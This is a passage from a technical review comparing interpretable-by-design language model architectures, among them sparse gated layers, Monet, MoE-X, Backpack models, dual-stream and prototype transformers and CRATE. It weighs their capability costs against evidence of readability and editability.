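3. The eight neurons with the highest scores run, and the rest do nothing.
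4. Each selected neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and multiplies it by the neuron's score. It then adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream.
5. Sixteen such channels run side by side, each with its own neurons, so the layer uses 128 of its 160,000 neurons on each token, or 0.08%.

The neurons in sgatlin have no activation function. A network usually needs one, because a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer. In sgatlin, selecting the top eight makes the network nonlinear instead. Adding an activation function made the model worse. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, a ReLU raised the perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by 0.15 nats.

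Omitting the activation function also makes the layer easier to interpret. The only nonlinear part of the computation is the choice of neurons and their scores, so once these are set for a token, the layer multiplies that token by a single matrix, which can be studied with ordinary linear algebra.

Schug ran an IsoFLOP comparison at four compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, using models of up to 4 billion parameters. At equal training compute, sgatlin had better perplexity than dense layers. It was also competitive with an ordinary mixture of experts, which ran 2 of its 16 experts on each token, and with PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts that do have an activation function.

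On this evidence, making a model interpretable causes no loss of capability at equal training compute, and may improve it. The comparison with the other sparse layers, which also shows no sign of a loss, matters more than the comparison with a dense baseline. Sparse models as a group outperform dense ones at equal FLOPs because they can hold more knowledge for the same amount of arithmetic, and this advantage could hide a loss caused by making the model interpretable.

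Comparing models at equal FLOPs also favours sgatlin because current chips are fast at dense arithmetic and slow at fetching 128 scattered neurons from memory. Schug acknowledges that the result doesn't translate directly into training time. All 4 billion parameters also have to be held in memory, even though the model uses few of them at a time. However, Schug chose the learning rate and other settings by tuning a dense model, which probably favoured the dense baselines. The largest compute budget was about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which is tiny by commercial standards.

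### What sgatlin's gates reveal

The readability tests used a much smaller, four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for young children. Schug treated the neurons the gate selected, along with their scores, as a fingerprint of what the layer was doing, and compared these fingerprints across tokens.

Similar tokens tended to have similar fingerprints. On a map of the second layer's fingerprints, the characters' names formed a group with the pronouns nearby, and the forms of "to be" were grouped together. Some clusters had no obvious connection to the current token. Schug also took the sentence "Max had a red collar that he wore every day" and its surrounding text, and searched other stories for the closest fingerprints. For "dog", the search found tokens such as "kitten" and "bunny", and for "Max" it found other names. For "wore", even the nearest matches were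 far away and had no clear connection to the word.

The last test was causal and used the stories' frequent pairing of a noun with an adjective, as in "The turtle was slow". Schug ran the model on the opening of one such sentence but forced it to use the neurons that the gate had selected for a different noun. If the selection holds the fact, the prediction should shift towards the other noun's adjective. It shifted moderately, and more when Schug made the swap at the noun than at the word "was". Schug suggests that other parts of the model, such as the token embeddings, may hold the rest of this information.

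These tests show that the gate's choices carry meaning, but they provide little evidence about whether each neuron has one meaning, because they always examined a whole set of neurons. Schug also did not run the same tests on a dense model, where nearby tokens might have similar activations too. The perplexity and readability results come from different models, so nobody yet knows how readable the 4-billion-parameter versions are.

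### Monet and MoE-X

*MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) introduces Monet, a model with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many experts separately would take a lot of memory, so Monet stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves. Any first half can combine with any second half, which gives 512 × 512 experts. The drawback is that many experts share parts.

Park and colleagues compared Monet with dense Llama-style models at three sizes, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks for the better of the two Monet versions.

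| Monet's parameters | Dense model's parameters | Monet, no examples in the prompt | Dense | Monet, five examples | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 million | 770 million | 45.3% | 46.3% | 48.5% | 49.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 47.8% | 48.4% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 4.1 billion | 3.8 billion | 51.1% | 52.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Monet scores slightly lower at every size, by 0.6 to 1.7 points, even with 8–10% more parameters. The gap shows no sign of shrinking as the models grow. Post hoc methods also lower performance. When Park and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, with those of sparse autoencoders, its average score fell from 57.1% to 47.3%.

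They argue for readability partly by listing the tokens for which the gate relies most heavily on a given expert. One expert responds to US states and another to chemical formulas. They also describe two experts that distinguish uses of "Bay", one for "Bayesian" and the other for places like the Bay Area. But seven of the ten tokens listed for the second are "Water", in phrases such as "San Diego County Water Authority". That expert may well have one meaning, such as regional public bodies, but then the label is wrong. Lists of top tokens also miss what the SoLU ratings miss.

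The removal experiments are better evidence. In a version of Monet trained on code, the researchers found experts that specialised in one programming language and deleted them. The model's score on that language fell by 9 points (JavaScript) to 31 points (Python), while the average for the other languages fell by less than 2 points. In a similar experiment, removing the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text made toxic output less likely and left the general benchmark average at 47.8%. Groups of experts therefore separate broad subjects quite well, but these experiments would not detect an expert that mixed two unrelated Python features.

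MoE-X goes back to fewer, larger experts. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, used eight per layer and ran two on each token. To make the neurons easier to interpret, they changed the activation function and the gate. Replacing the GeLU with a ReLU cut the number of active neurons from nearly all 4,096 to about 166. The new gate estimates from each expert's weights how many of its neurons would fire on the token and picks the experts with the fewest, rather than learning freely which experts to use.

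They tested the design on chess, where the right answer is known. They trained small language models on the text records of games and checked whether neurons tracked facts about the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3". There are 768 such facts, for 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares. The coverage score, from 0 to 1, averages how well the best neuron for each fact detects it. The reconstruction score measures how much of the board one can rebuild using only neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they fire. All the models had the same number of active parameters.

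| Design | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense baseline (GeLU) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, better version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch Transformer (ordinary mixture of experts) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The losses are nearly identical, but the readability scores differ widely. SoLU and Monet, both built to be readable, score below the plain dense model. Yang and colleagues attribute Monet's low score to its shared parts, which stop the experts from working independently. The Switch Transformer, which wasn't designed for readability, scores much higher than either. These scores don't count clear meanings that involve more than a single square, such as "the king is in check".

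Much of MoE-X's lead in the table may come from its starting point, because Yang and colleagues started it from the weights of a trained dense model and then trained it further. A version trained from scratch reached a reconstruction score of only 0.657, slightly below the 0.674 of a dense model that had received extra training. Its coverage was still a little higher, at 0.398 against 0.377.

On ordinary text, MoE-X had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models, but it used about 50% more parameters per token. The Switch Transformer is a fairer baseline because it has the same number of active parameters. On web text, the smaller MoE-X was worse than its Switch counterpart by 0.06 nats, and the larger one was better by 0.04. Results on three other test sets were also mixed. If making a mixture of experts more interpretable in this way hurts its performance, these experiments were too small to detect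 it.

### Whether gates can hide meanings too

SoLU's hidden features came back through weak activations. sgatlin has no LayerNorm between its neurons and the residual stream, so nothing there automatically amplifies a suppressed pattern. Yang and colleagues tested MoE-X for the problem directly. A language model wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second copy used the description to predict which passages would activate it. The passages came in equal numbers from each tenth of the neuron's activation range, from the weakest to the strongest. The small MoE-X did about as well as the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the larger one did better. If the raters of SoLU's neurons had sampled passages this way, they would probably have caught some of what they missed.

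A gate also lets a model encode meanings in combinations of neurons or experts. A comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a LessWrong progress report about a model with experts like PEER's and Monet's, gives an example. One expert firing alone could mean "dog", another alone could mean "cat", and both together could mean "bird". Someone who studied the experts one at a time would find a confusing mix of dogs and birds in one, and cats and birds in the other. Training for lower loss rewards such codes. An sgatlin channel that selects eight of 10,000 neurons has an enormous number of possible combinations, even though the shared keys rule out most of them.

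The report's author, whose model runs up to 12 experts per layer on each token, proposes testing whether two experts fire together about as often as their separate frequencies predict, as they should if experts are monosemantic. A higher rate wouldn't necessarily mean that the experts have several meanings, because an expert for Python and an expert for indented lines should often fire together when the text is Python code. In sgatlin, neurons that share a key also tend to fire together because of how the gate scores them.

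Some indirect evidence suggests that combinations of neurons matter less in sparse models than in dense ones. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), Herbst, Lee and Wermter trained simple classifiers to detect concepts from a limited number of neurons. In dense models, a classifier given only one neuron often did badly and improved when given more, which suggests that the concept was spread across several neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly enough. Across the twelve models tested, the units were cleaner when fewer experts ran at once. A code like the one for "bird" would have made single neurons less accurate, at least if the test passages included both meanings. The test would not have detected a neuron's unrelated uses elsewhere in the text.

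These models were ordinary mixtures of experts, trained only to predict text well. Their cleaner neurons resulted from an architecture that developers already use to save compute, so they involved no loss of capability compared with the models people would have built anyway. Gates therefore look like a better option than SoLU, although no one has shown that they produce neurons with only one meaning.

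All of these designs change the MLP but not attention, and Schug lists this among sgatlin's limitations. Information that the neurons don't carry can still pass through attention and the residual stream, where features have no neurons of their own to align with.

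## Backpack models and other designs with separate information channels

In an ordinary transformer, every layer adds to the same residual stream, so by the last layer it is hard to tell which word contributed what. A Backpack avoids this by building each prediction from vectors that belong to individual words. Two designs from 2026 separate information earlier in the model. The Dual-Stream Transformer splits the residual stream in two, and the Prototype Transformer replaces attention with 32 channels per layer.

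### How a Backpack makes a prediction

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues introduced the design in *Backpack Language Models* (2023). It predicts the next token in four steps:

1. Each token in the vocabulary has several sense vectors, usually 16, which are the same wherever the token appears.
2. A transformer processes the passage so far and gives a weight to every sense of every token in it. The weights are never negative. For each sense number, they add up to 1 across the passage.
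3. The model multiplies each sense vector by its weight and adds up the results.
4. The output table converts this sum into logits.

In symbols, the prediction after token i is

logits = E · Σⱼ Σₗ αᵢⱼₗ C(xⱼ)ₗ

where C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of the token at position j, αᵢⱼₗ is its weight, and E is the output table. Nothing nonlinear happens between the senses and the logits, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each sense of each earlier word added to the score of any possible next token.

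Suppose the text so far is "river bank", each word has two senses, and the only possible next words are "flooded" and "lent". With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Sense | Weight | Score for "flooded" | Score for "lent" | Added to "flooded" | Added to "lent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river 1 (water) | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| bank 1 (land by a river) | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
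| river 2 (boats) | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| bank 2 (money) | 0.1 | −1 | 5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Logit | | | | 3.8 | 0.5 |

The probability of "flooded" is e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + e^0.5), or about 96%.

Suppose someone edits the money sense of "bank" so that its score for "lent" is 0 instead of 5. The logit for "lent" falls by five times the weight of the money sense. The drop is 0.5 here, where the weight is 0.1, and would be 4 in a sentence about loans where the weight was 0.8. The edit can't raise that logit in any context, because weights are never negative. It also doesn't change the weights, because the transformer computes them from the words' embeddings, not their sense vectors. In an ordinary transformer, a changed embedding passes through every nonlinear layer, and its effect can differ from one context to the next.

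This guarantee covers only the logits for a given passage. The probability of "lent" also depends on the other logits, and when the model writes a longer text, changing one word changes the passage that determines the next weights.

How the model chooses the weights remains opaque. In the largest model of the 2023 paper, the transformer that computes them has 124 million of the 170 million parameters. A person can see that the money sense received a weight of 0.1, but not why. If a sentence contains "not", the transformer has to recognise the negation and shift weight to other senses, and a person cannot see how it does this. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, but add that "we believe no architecture is."

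The senses are not dictionary meanings either. One sense of "science" promotes words that often follow it, such as "fiction", another promotes "replication" and "citation", and a third promotes "settled". Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026), who adapted a Backpack to new languages, warn in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* that its senses are not discrete, interpretable categories.

### What the sense vectors cost

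Hewitt and colleagues compared each Backpack with a dense baseline the same size as the Backpack's internal transformer. Each Backpack therefore had more parameters than its baseline, and nearly all of the extra parameters were for the senses. They trained every model on 52 billion tokens of web text.

| Backpack's parameters | Baseline's parameters | Backpack's perplexity | Baseline's perplexity | Backpack's advantage in loss |
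|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 30 million | 31.5 | 34.4 | 0.088 nats |
| 100 million | 70 million | 23.5 | 24.5 | 0.042 nats |
| 170 million | 124 million | 20.1 | 20.2 | 0.005 nats |

At the largest size, the Backpack needed about 1.37 times as many parameters as a dense baseline with the same loss, and it took about 1.4 times as long to run. The extra parameters clearly improved the model at the smallest size but made almost no difference at the largest. That is a bad sign for bigger Backpacks, although the researchers trained only one pair of models at the largest size.

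The Backpacks differed from their baselines more on some tasks than in loss. On LAMBADA, where a model must guess the last word of a passage from distant context, the largest Backpack was right 37.5% of the time and its baseline 34.9%. On BLiMP, a test of English grammar, the same Backpack scored 76.3% and its baseline 81.9%. The Backpacks' deficit on BLiMP grew with model size, from 2.2 points to 4.2 and then 5.6.

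Using more sense vectors per token improves prediction but leaves more vectors to inspect. In shorter training runs, going from one sense per token to 64 lowered the perplexity from 38.6 to 24.1, which is a reduction in loss of 0.47 nats per token. At 64 senses per token, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than three million sense vectors.

The Backpack's advantage also disappeared at larger sizes in Chinese. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (Sun and Hewitt, 2023) found that a Backpack with 27 million parameters beat a transformer with 18 million (perplexity 16.25 against 16.66), but one with 134 million lost to a transformer with 104 million (9.18 against 8.87). The larger Backpack had only 29% more parameters than its transformer, compared with 50% for the smaller one, which may explain part of the reversal. Backpacks were also harder to train. The weighted sum is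 not normalised, so a batch of low-quality text could change the sense vectors drastically and disrupt training.

*Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) compares Backpacks with transformers at equal parameter count and training data. With about 70 million parameters, the original Backpack design had a perplexity of 24.60 on Wikipedia articles, against 21.09 for a transformer, a gap of 0.15 nats. With 350 million parameters, on web text, the perplexities were 20.48 and 18.02, a gap of 0.13 nats. By the simple scaling rule used earlier, the second gap corresponds to a compute multiplier of roughly 2.

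A differential Backpack narrows the gap by allowing negative weights. The original Backpack can ignore the river sense of "bank" but cannot subtract it. The differential version computes two sets of weights and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first. This lowered the perplexity to 23.52 at the smaller size and 19.96 at the larger one, closing 31% and 21% of the gap, but training ran 12–16% slower. The contributions still add up exactly, but edits become less predictable. Because a sense can now have a weight of either sign, an edit that lowers a word's score in one context can raise it in another.

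Subtraction did not mainly serve to rule out wrong meanings. When Skianis and colleagues disabled it in the trained model, predictions worsened slightly less after words with many meanings than after words with one. The weights did fit that purpose in one example, where the river sense of "bank" had a weight of −0.10 in a sentence about a river and −0.50 in one about finance.

To find the source of the remaining gap, they added a nonlinear layer after the weighted sum, which made the contributions inexact. This improved perplexity from 23.52 to 23.09, closing 18% of the gap. They attribute the other 82% to having fewer layers, because the sense parameters left room for 8 transformer layers, while the baseline had 14. An ordinary 8-layer transformer with 51 million parameters reached a perplexity of 23.38.

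Skianis and colleagues conclude that the linear sum barely reduces capability. But the sense vectors are also part of what makes the model readable, so their parameters should be counted as overhead. In this comparison, 19 million extra parameters brought no improvement over the plain 8-layer model.

Each prediction of a Backpack model can be explained fairly briefly. Up to 8,192 weighted senses can contribute to a prediction, 16 for each of 512 tokens. Keeping only the ten largest contributions lowered the log-probability of the correct token by about 1.2 nats, leaving the token with roughly 30% of its original probability. Keeping ten random contributions lowered the log-probability by 7.8 nats.

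### Editing the senses

Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many job titles carries a gender stereotype. For "nurse", it promotes "She" and penalises "himself". They measured bias on simple prompts with one job title each, such as "My CEO said that". The score was the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" divided by the smaller, so an unbiased model would score 1. Removing sense 10 from the job titles lowered the Backpack's average score from 4.34 to 2.88, and tuning how much to remove for each job lowered it to 2.16. In the dense baseline, removing the difference between "he" and "she" from the job titles' embeddings lowered the score only from 7.02 to 6.72.

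Raising the weights of a Backpack model's senses related to a topic steered its generated text toward that topic. At the strongest setting, a classifier judged 35% of the texts to be on the requested topic, up from 7%. An older method that steers ordinary transformers reached 38%, but its output resembled natural text much less.

To edit a fact, they replaced the part of each sense of "MacBook" that promotes "Apple" with one that promotes "HP". The edited model then continued a sentence about the MacBook with a remark on HP's computing strategy. The paper gives only sample texts for this experiment, so it doesn't show how often such edits work.

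Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, automated the process and measured the results. They gave the 170-million-parameter Backpack one simple example of each behaviour they wanted, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", then tested the model on more complex text. Their method, sense finetuning, selects about ten of the model's roughly 800,000 sense vectors that have more weight in the example than in general text. It moves only those vectors towards the output embedding of the right answer.

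The researchers also limited how far the loss on general text could rise. The table gives the average improvement in success rate across six tasks, starting from 29.6%. LoRA is a common method that trains a small addition to the model's weights.

| Largest permitted rise in loss | Adjusting all parameters | LoRA | Sense finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7 points | 3.4 points | 8.6 points |
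| 0.01% | 0.8 points | 0.6 points | 6.0 points |
| 0.001% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points | 4.8 points |

At the strictest limit, most of the improvement came from balancing "he" and "she" (12.0 points) and conjugating rare verbs (10.6 points). Success on capital cities rose by only 2.6 points and on the names of chief executives by 1.6. At the looser limits, the edits also made the model somewhat worse at related text that they should not have affected. An edited sense makes its new answer more likely wherever it receives weight, including in paragraphs that call for a different city in the same country.

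Edits to a small Backpack can also be transferred to a larger model. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues took the difference between the edited and unedited Backpack's log-probabilities and added it to those of GPT-J, an ordinary transformer with 6 billion parameters. Under the strictest limit on capability loss, this improved GPT-J's success rate by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for LoRA applied directly to GPT-J. Under the loosest limit, direct training did better, with a gain of 11.5 points compared with 8.3. The method gives GPT-J some of the Backpack's editability while keeping capability loss within the limit, but it doesn't make GPT-J easier to interpret.

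### Attempts to go beyond small Backpacks

The largest Backpacks trained from scratch appear to be the 350-million-parameter models of Skianis and colleagues. Whether the design works at billions of parameters is still unknown.

Converting an existing model into a Backpack would take less compute than training a large one from scratch, but Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, found that conversion made prediction much worse. They tried several ways of converting SmolLM2-360M, an ordinary transformer with 360 million parameters. Its perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357, and its score on a test of factual recall fell from 32% to between 4% and 12%.

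They attribute the collapse to having only 32 senses, which they argue are too few to reproduce the vectors the original model uses to make predictions. Thirty-two directions capture 85% of the variation in those vectors, and capturing 99% takes 697. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because the available sense vectors change with the words in the passage and can together span more than 32 directions. Backpacks trained from scratch don't collapse this way, so the failure is evidence against converting existing models more than against the Backpack design.

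Cruz and Aji then left SmolLM2 frozen and added a sense pathway beside it. They added a weighted sum of senses, multiplied by a gate that started at zero, to the model's final vector. Perplexity stayed at 25.09 and the senses were useful for steering, but predictions still depend on the original opaque pathway. Designers of additive concept modules, which also make the output layer readable, must similarly choose how much to leave outside the readable sum.

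### Two residual streams and isolated heads

A Backpack is readable only at its output, whereas Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, impose structure on every layer. They split the residual stream into a token stream and a context stream. Only attention can change the token stream, which starts as the token embeddings, and only the feed-forward layers (MLPs) can change the context stream, which starts at zero. Both kinds of layer can use the sum of the two streams, but the content that attention moves between positions comes only from the token stream.

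The design also restricts how attention heads mix. A head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer, here six. In an ordinary transformer, a dense matrix blends the outputs of all heads. Kerce and Fox tested two alternatives:

- With independent mixing, each head keeps to its own slice of the stream.
- With Kronecker mixing, a head can add a scaled copy of another head's whole vector to its own. If the first head holds (1, 2), the second holds (3, 4), and the weight between them is 0.5, the first becomes (2.5, 4). A table of 36 numbers describes all the traffic among six heads, where a dense matrix would need about 266,000.

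They trained models of about 29 million parameters on teaching materials for schoolchildren.

| Attention heads | Feed-forward layers | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

Kerce and Fox recommend the model with the 2.5% figure as the best compromise, but its feed-forward layers are as entangled as before. Isolating those layers as well accounts for more than half of the 7.9%.

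The baseline in this table already has two streams. In a separate experiment, merging them into one lowered the loss from 2.67 to 2.58, so the split raises the loss by about 3%. If the two increases combine, the recommended design is roughly 6% worse than an ordinary transformer. But dividing a matrix into six independent blocks removes five-sixths of its weights, so the restricted models are smaller than the dense one. The penalty might be smaller at equal parameter count.

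The evidence that the models are readable is modest. In the version with independent attention heads, one head identified the noun that a pronoun or description referred to in 48% of cases, while several heads in the dense model each did so in 25–30%. Kerce and Fox also sharpened attention after training until each head focused almost entirely on one token. This raised the loss by 16% with Kronecker mixing, 20% in the dense model and 27% with independent heads. They interpret the limited increases as a sign that the models learn discrete algorithms, but the loss rose less in the dense model than in the one with independent heads. They also caution that performance may suffer more in large models trained on varied text.

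### Prototype channels instead of attention

Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, removed attention altogether. In each layer of their model, ProtoT, 32 channels carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each channel has a prototype, a learned vector that controls what enters and leaves it:

1. A write gate compares each token's vector with the 32 prototypes and divides the token's content among the channels, with the largest shares going to the closest matches.
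2. Each channel keeps a running average of its contents. Older tokens fade at a rate that the channel learns in training.
3. A read gate compares the current token's vector with the prototypes to set how much it takes from each channel.

A channel that averaged unrelated subjects would blur them, so training favors giving each channel its own subject. Computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas with attention it grows with the square of the length.

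The baselines were a transformer in the style of Meta's Llama 3 and two designs, Mamba and DeltaNet, whose computation also grows in proportion to the length of the text. All had the same width and depth. The table shows the largest runs, which used 12 layers and about 250 million tokens of web text. The models were tested on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests, after further training.

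| Model | Perplexity | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-style transformer | 25.8 | 71.6% |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6% |
| ProtoT | 29.5 | 67.6% |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5% |

An AI judge preferred ProtoT's writing to the Llama-style model's, by a margin equivalent to winning about 57% of comparisons. But ProtoT trained less than half as fast, and it generated text faster only with contexts of about 32,000 tokens or more.

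Yordanov and colleagues report that ProtoT keeps pace with the transformer as both grow, based on perplexity that was 15.0% higher than the transformer's in the small runs and 14.3% higher in the large ones. In nats, the gap in loss was also nearly constant, at 0.140 and then 0.134, while the transformer's loss fell from 4.37 to 3.25. If the gap stayed that steady in larger models, ProtoT would need a growing multiple of the transformer's compute to match its loss, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. ProtoT also gained much less than the transformer from longer contexts, probably because everything it retains about earlier text has to fit into its running averages.

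To measure readability, the researchers showed GPT-5.1 the text that most strongly activated each prototype and asked it to count the unrelated themes. It counted 3.9 per prototype on average, compared with 5.0 for the transformer's attention heads and 4.3 for the better set of sparse autoencoder features. By this measure, prototypes are still polysemantic, though somewhat less so than the alternatives.

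Editing a prototype also has less predictable effects than editing a Backpack's sense. One prototype in a late layer responds to words like "women" and "girls". In a sentence about inequality in sport, blocking its write gate lowered the probability of "women", initially about 3%, by 17%. Blocking its read gate instead raised the probability by 8%. Across the test sentences, blocking the write gate lowered the probability by 3% on average and barely affected the other words. The edits do little damage, but what a channel carries still passes through later nonlinear layers, so nobody can calculate an edit's effect from the prototype alone.

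## White-box transformers derived from a compression objective

The designs so far start from an ordinary transformer and restrict it. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from a mathematical definition of a good representation and derives a network whose layers are meant to improve the representation step by step. The resulting network, CRATE (short for "coding rate transformer"), still looks much like a transformer, with an attention-like part in each layer followed by a part that replaces the MLP.

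### The objective

Suppose a passage has n tokens and a layer represents each as a vector of d numbers. Together, the vectors form a matrix Z. Yu and colleagues want the vectors to fall into groups, each confined to its own small set of directions, called a subspace. The groups should differ from one another as much as possible, and most of the numbers should be zero. Their objective, sparse rate reduction, combines these aims in one score, which should be as high as possible:

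R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

- R(Z), the coding rate, estimates how much information it takes to store all the vectors to a given precision. It is high when they spread out in many directions.
- Rᶜ(Z) estimates the cost of storing them subspace by subspace. It is low when each vector fits into one subspace.
- ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries, and λ is the penalty for each.

The two rates are

R(Z) = ½ ln det(I + αZᵀZ)

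Rᶜ(Z) = Σₖ ½ ln det(I + β(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))

where Uₖ holds the p directions of subspace k. If ε is the permitted error, then α = d/(nε²) and β = p/(nε²). The determinant (det) grows with the volume that the vectors span.

For a small example, take two tokens in two dimensions, with each axis as a subspace, ε² = 0.1 and λ = 0.1.

| The two vectors | R | Rᶜ | Nonzero entries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
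| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2.40 | 1.79 | 2 | 0.41 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 2.40 | 1.79 | 4 | 0.21 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1.52 | 1.20 | 2 | 0.12 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1.52 | 1.79 | 4 | −0.67 |

The best arrangement gives each token its own axis. Putting both tokens on one axis reduces the storage they need but erases the difference between them. The second row has the same rates as the first, so only the sparsity term favours vectors that line up with single coordinates.

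### From the objective to a layer

An optimisation algorithm can improve a score by taking small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. Each layer of CRATE performs roughly one such step, in two halves.

The first half lowers Rᶜ. Its exact gradient requires inverting a matrix for every subspace, which is too slow, so Yu and colleagues use the approximation (I + M)⁻¹ ≈ I − M. They also pass the similarities between tokens through a softmax. For each subspace, the layer then does the following:

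1. It projects every token's vector onto the subspace.
2. It compares each pair of projected vectors.
3. The softmax turns each token's similarities into weights that add up to 1.
4. The layer averages the projected vectors with these weights and mixes the result into the token's own vector.

CRATE's attention has one head per subspace. An ordinary head uses two matrices to match tokens and a third to determine what content to pass on. CRATE uses a single matrix in place of all three. Tokens that resemble each other within a subspace move closer together, which compresses them.

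The second half should raise R and reduce the number of nonzero entries. The gradient of R needs another slow matrix inverse, so Yu and colleagues avoid it by introducing a dictionary D, a matrix whose columns are directions. The layer looks for a sparse code A, a short list of columns and weights that adds up to the token's vector. If the columns are at right angles to one another, the code has the same coding rate as the vector, so R needs no further attention. What remains is to minimise

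½‖Z − DA‖² + λ‖A‖₁

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in A, a substitute for counting nonzero entries that is easier to optimise. A standard algorithm called ISTA does this by repeating the update

A ← ReLU(A − ηDᵀ(DA − Z) − ηλ)

with step size η. The middle term accounts for what the current code already explains, and the last term pushes weak entries to zero. Each entry of A plays the part of a neuron's activation, so the neurons compete, as they do in SoLU.

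CRATE takes very few of these steps. The language models discussed below take two, starting from A = 0 with η = λ = 0.1. Suppose a token's vector equals the first of two dictionary directions, both of length 1, whose dot product is 0.8. The best code is (0.9, 0), which uses only the first direction. The first step gives (0.09, 0.07) and the second about (0.17, 0.13), so both neurons are still active. Training can lengthen the directions, which makes the steps larger, but a layer still isn't guaranteed to get close to the best code.

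### Two meanings of "white-box"

Yu and colleagues call a network white-box when "the motivation and structure of each network layer is well understood". People who want to inspect a model usually mean that they can tell what its trained neurons stand for. A network can meet the first definition without meeting the second, because understanding how a layer is designed doesn't necessarily reveal what its neurons represent after training.

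CRATE's derivation explains how a layer uses its subspaces and dictionary, but the model learns both by training to predict the next token. Sparse rate reduction is not part of the training loss. Nothing requires a dictionary direction to match an idea a person would recognise. Sparsity doesn't ensure this either, since Bricken and colleagues found neurons with several meanings even in models where only one neuron could fire at a time.

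Even the first sense holds only approximately. Replacing (I + M)⁻¹ with I − M works when M is small. If M is the single number 0.1, the approximation gives 0.90 instead of 0.91, but if M is 2, it gives −1 instead of ⅓. Yu and colleagues also replaced the matrix that the derivation prescribes for combining the heads with a freely trained one, because this made training much faster. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether a trained layer improves the objective.

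The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), which repeats the derivation, reports that successive layers of image models consistently lowered both the compression and the sparsity measures. The pattern was weaker in language models. In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) found that early in training, after 1.6 billion tokens, the codes became sparser from one layer to the next, as intended, but this trend faded with more training. They suspect that the model had become too closely fitted to next-token prediction.

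Two readers outside the project raised doubts in a LessWrong discussion of CRATE, *striking implications for learning theory interpretability*. The person who started the discussion hoped the derivation would make it possible to reason mathematically about a model's safety, but couldn't quite see how nearly perpendicular subspaces would fit with language models that have many more features than dimensions. A commenter found few concrete measurements of interpretability in the paper by Yu and colleagues and thought a good test would need a model with at least 7 billion parameters.

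### The loss of CRATE language models

Bai and Ma trained CRATE and GPT-2 models with the same widths and numbers of layers on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They used about 160 billion tokens for the 12-layer models and 100 billion for the others. To match GPT-2's number of neurons, they gave each dictionary four times as many directions as the token vectors have dimensions. That many directions can't all be at right angles to each other, which weakens the argument for leaving R out of the second half of the layer.

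| Layers | CRATE's parameters | GPT-2's parameters | CRATE's loss | GPT-2's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 million | 6.6 million | 4.06 | 3.83 | 0.23 nats |
| 2 | 6.6 million | 6.8 million | 3.55 | 3.23 | 0.32 nats |
| 3 | 6.7 million | 7.0 million | 3.46 | 3.11 | 0.35 nats |
| 6 | 56 million | 81 million | graph only | graph only | – |
| 12 | 81 million | 124 million | 2.29 | graph only | – |

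Bai and Ma describe CRATE's performance as close to GPT-2's at every size. That is generous for the small models, since a three-layer CRATE does worse than a two-layer GPT-2. At 12 layers, CRATE learned more slowly than GPT-2 and was still improving at the end of training, when GPT-2 had almost levelled off. Bai and Ma report that training it on 158 billion tokens instead of 79 billion lowered its loss from 2.38 to 2.29.

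The gap between the two models' losses grew from one layer to three, while both losses fell. The compute multiplier rose from about 2.6 to about 6 by the simple scaling rule used earlier, although that rule may not hold for networks this small. These three models are also weak evidence about scale, because about 95% of their parameters are in the token table and the largest is only 3–6% bigger than the smallest. The trend over the wider range, up to 81 million parameters for CRATE, can't be measured precisely because losses at 6 and 12 layers are not printed for both models.

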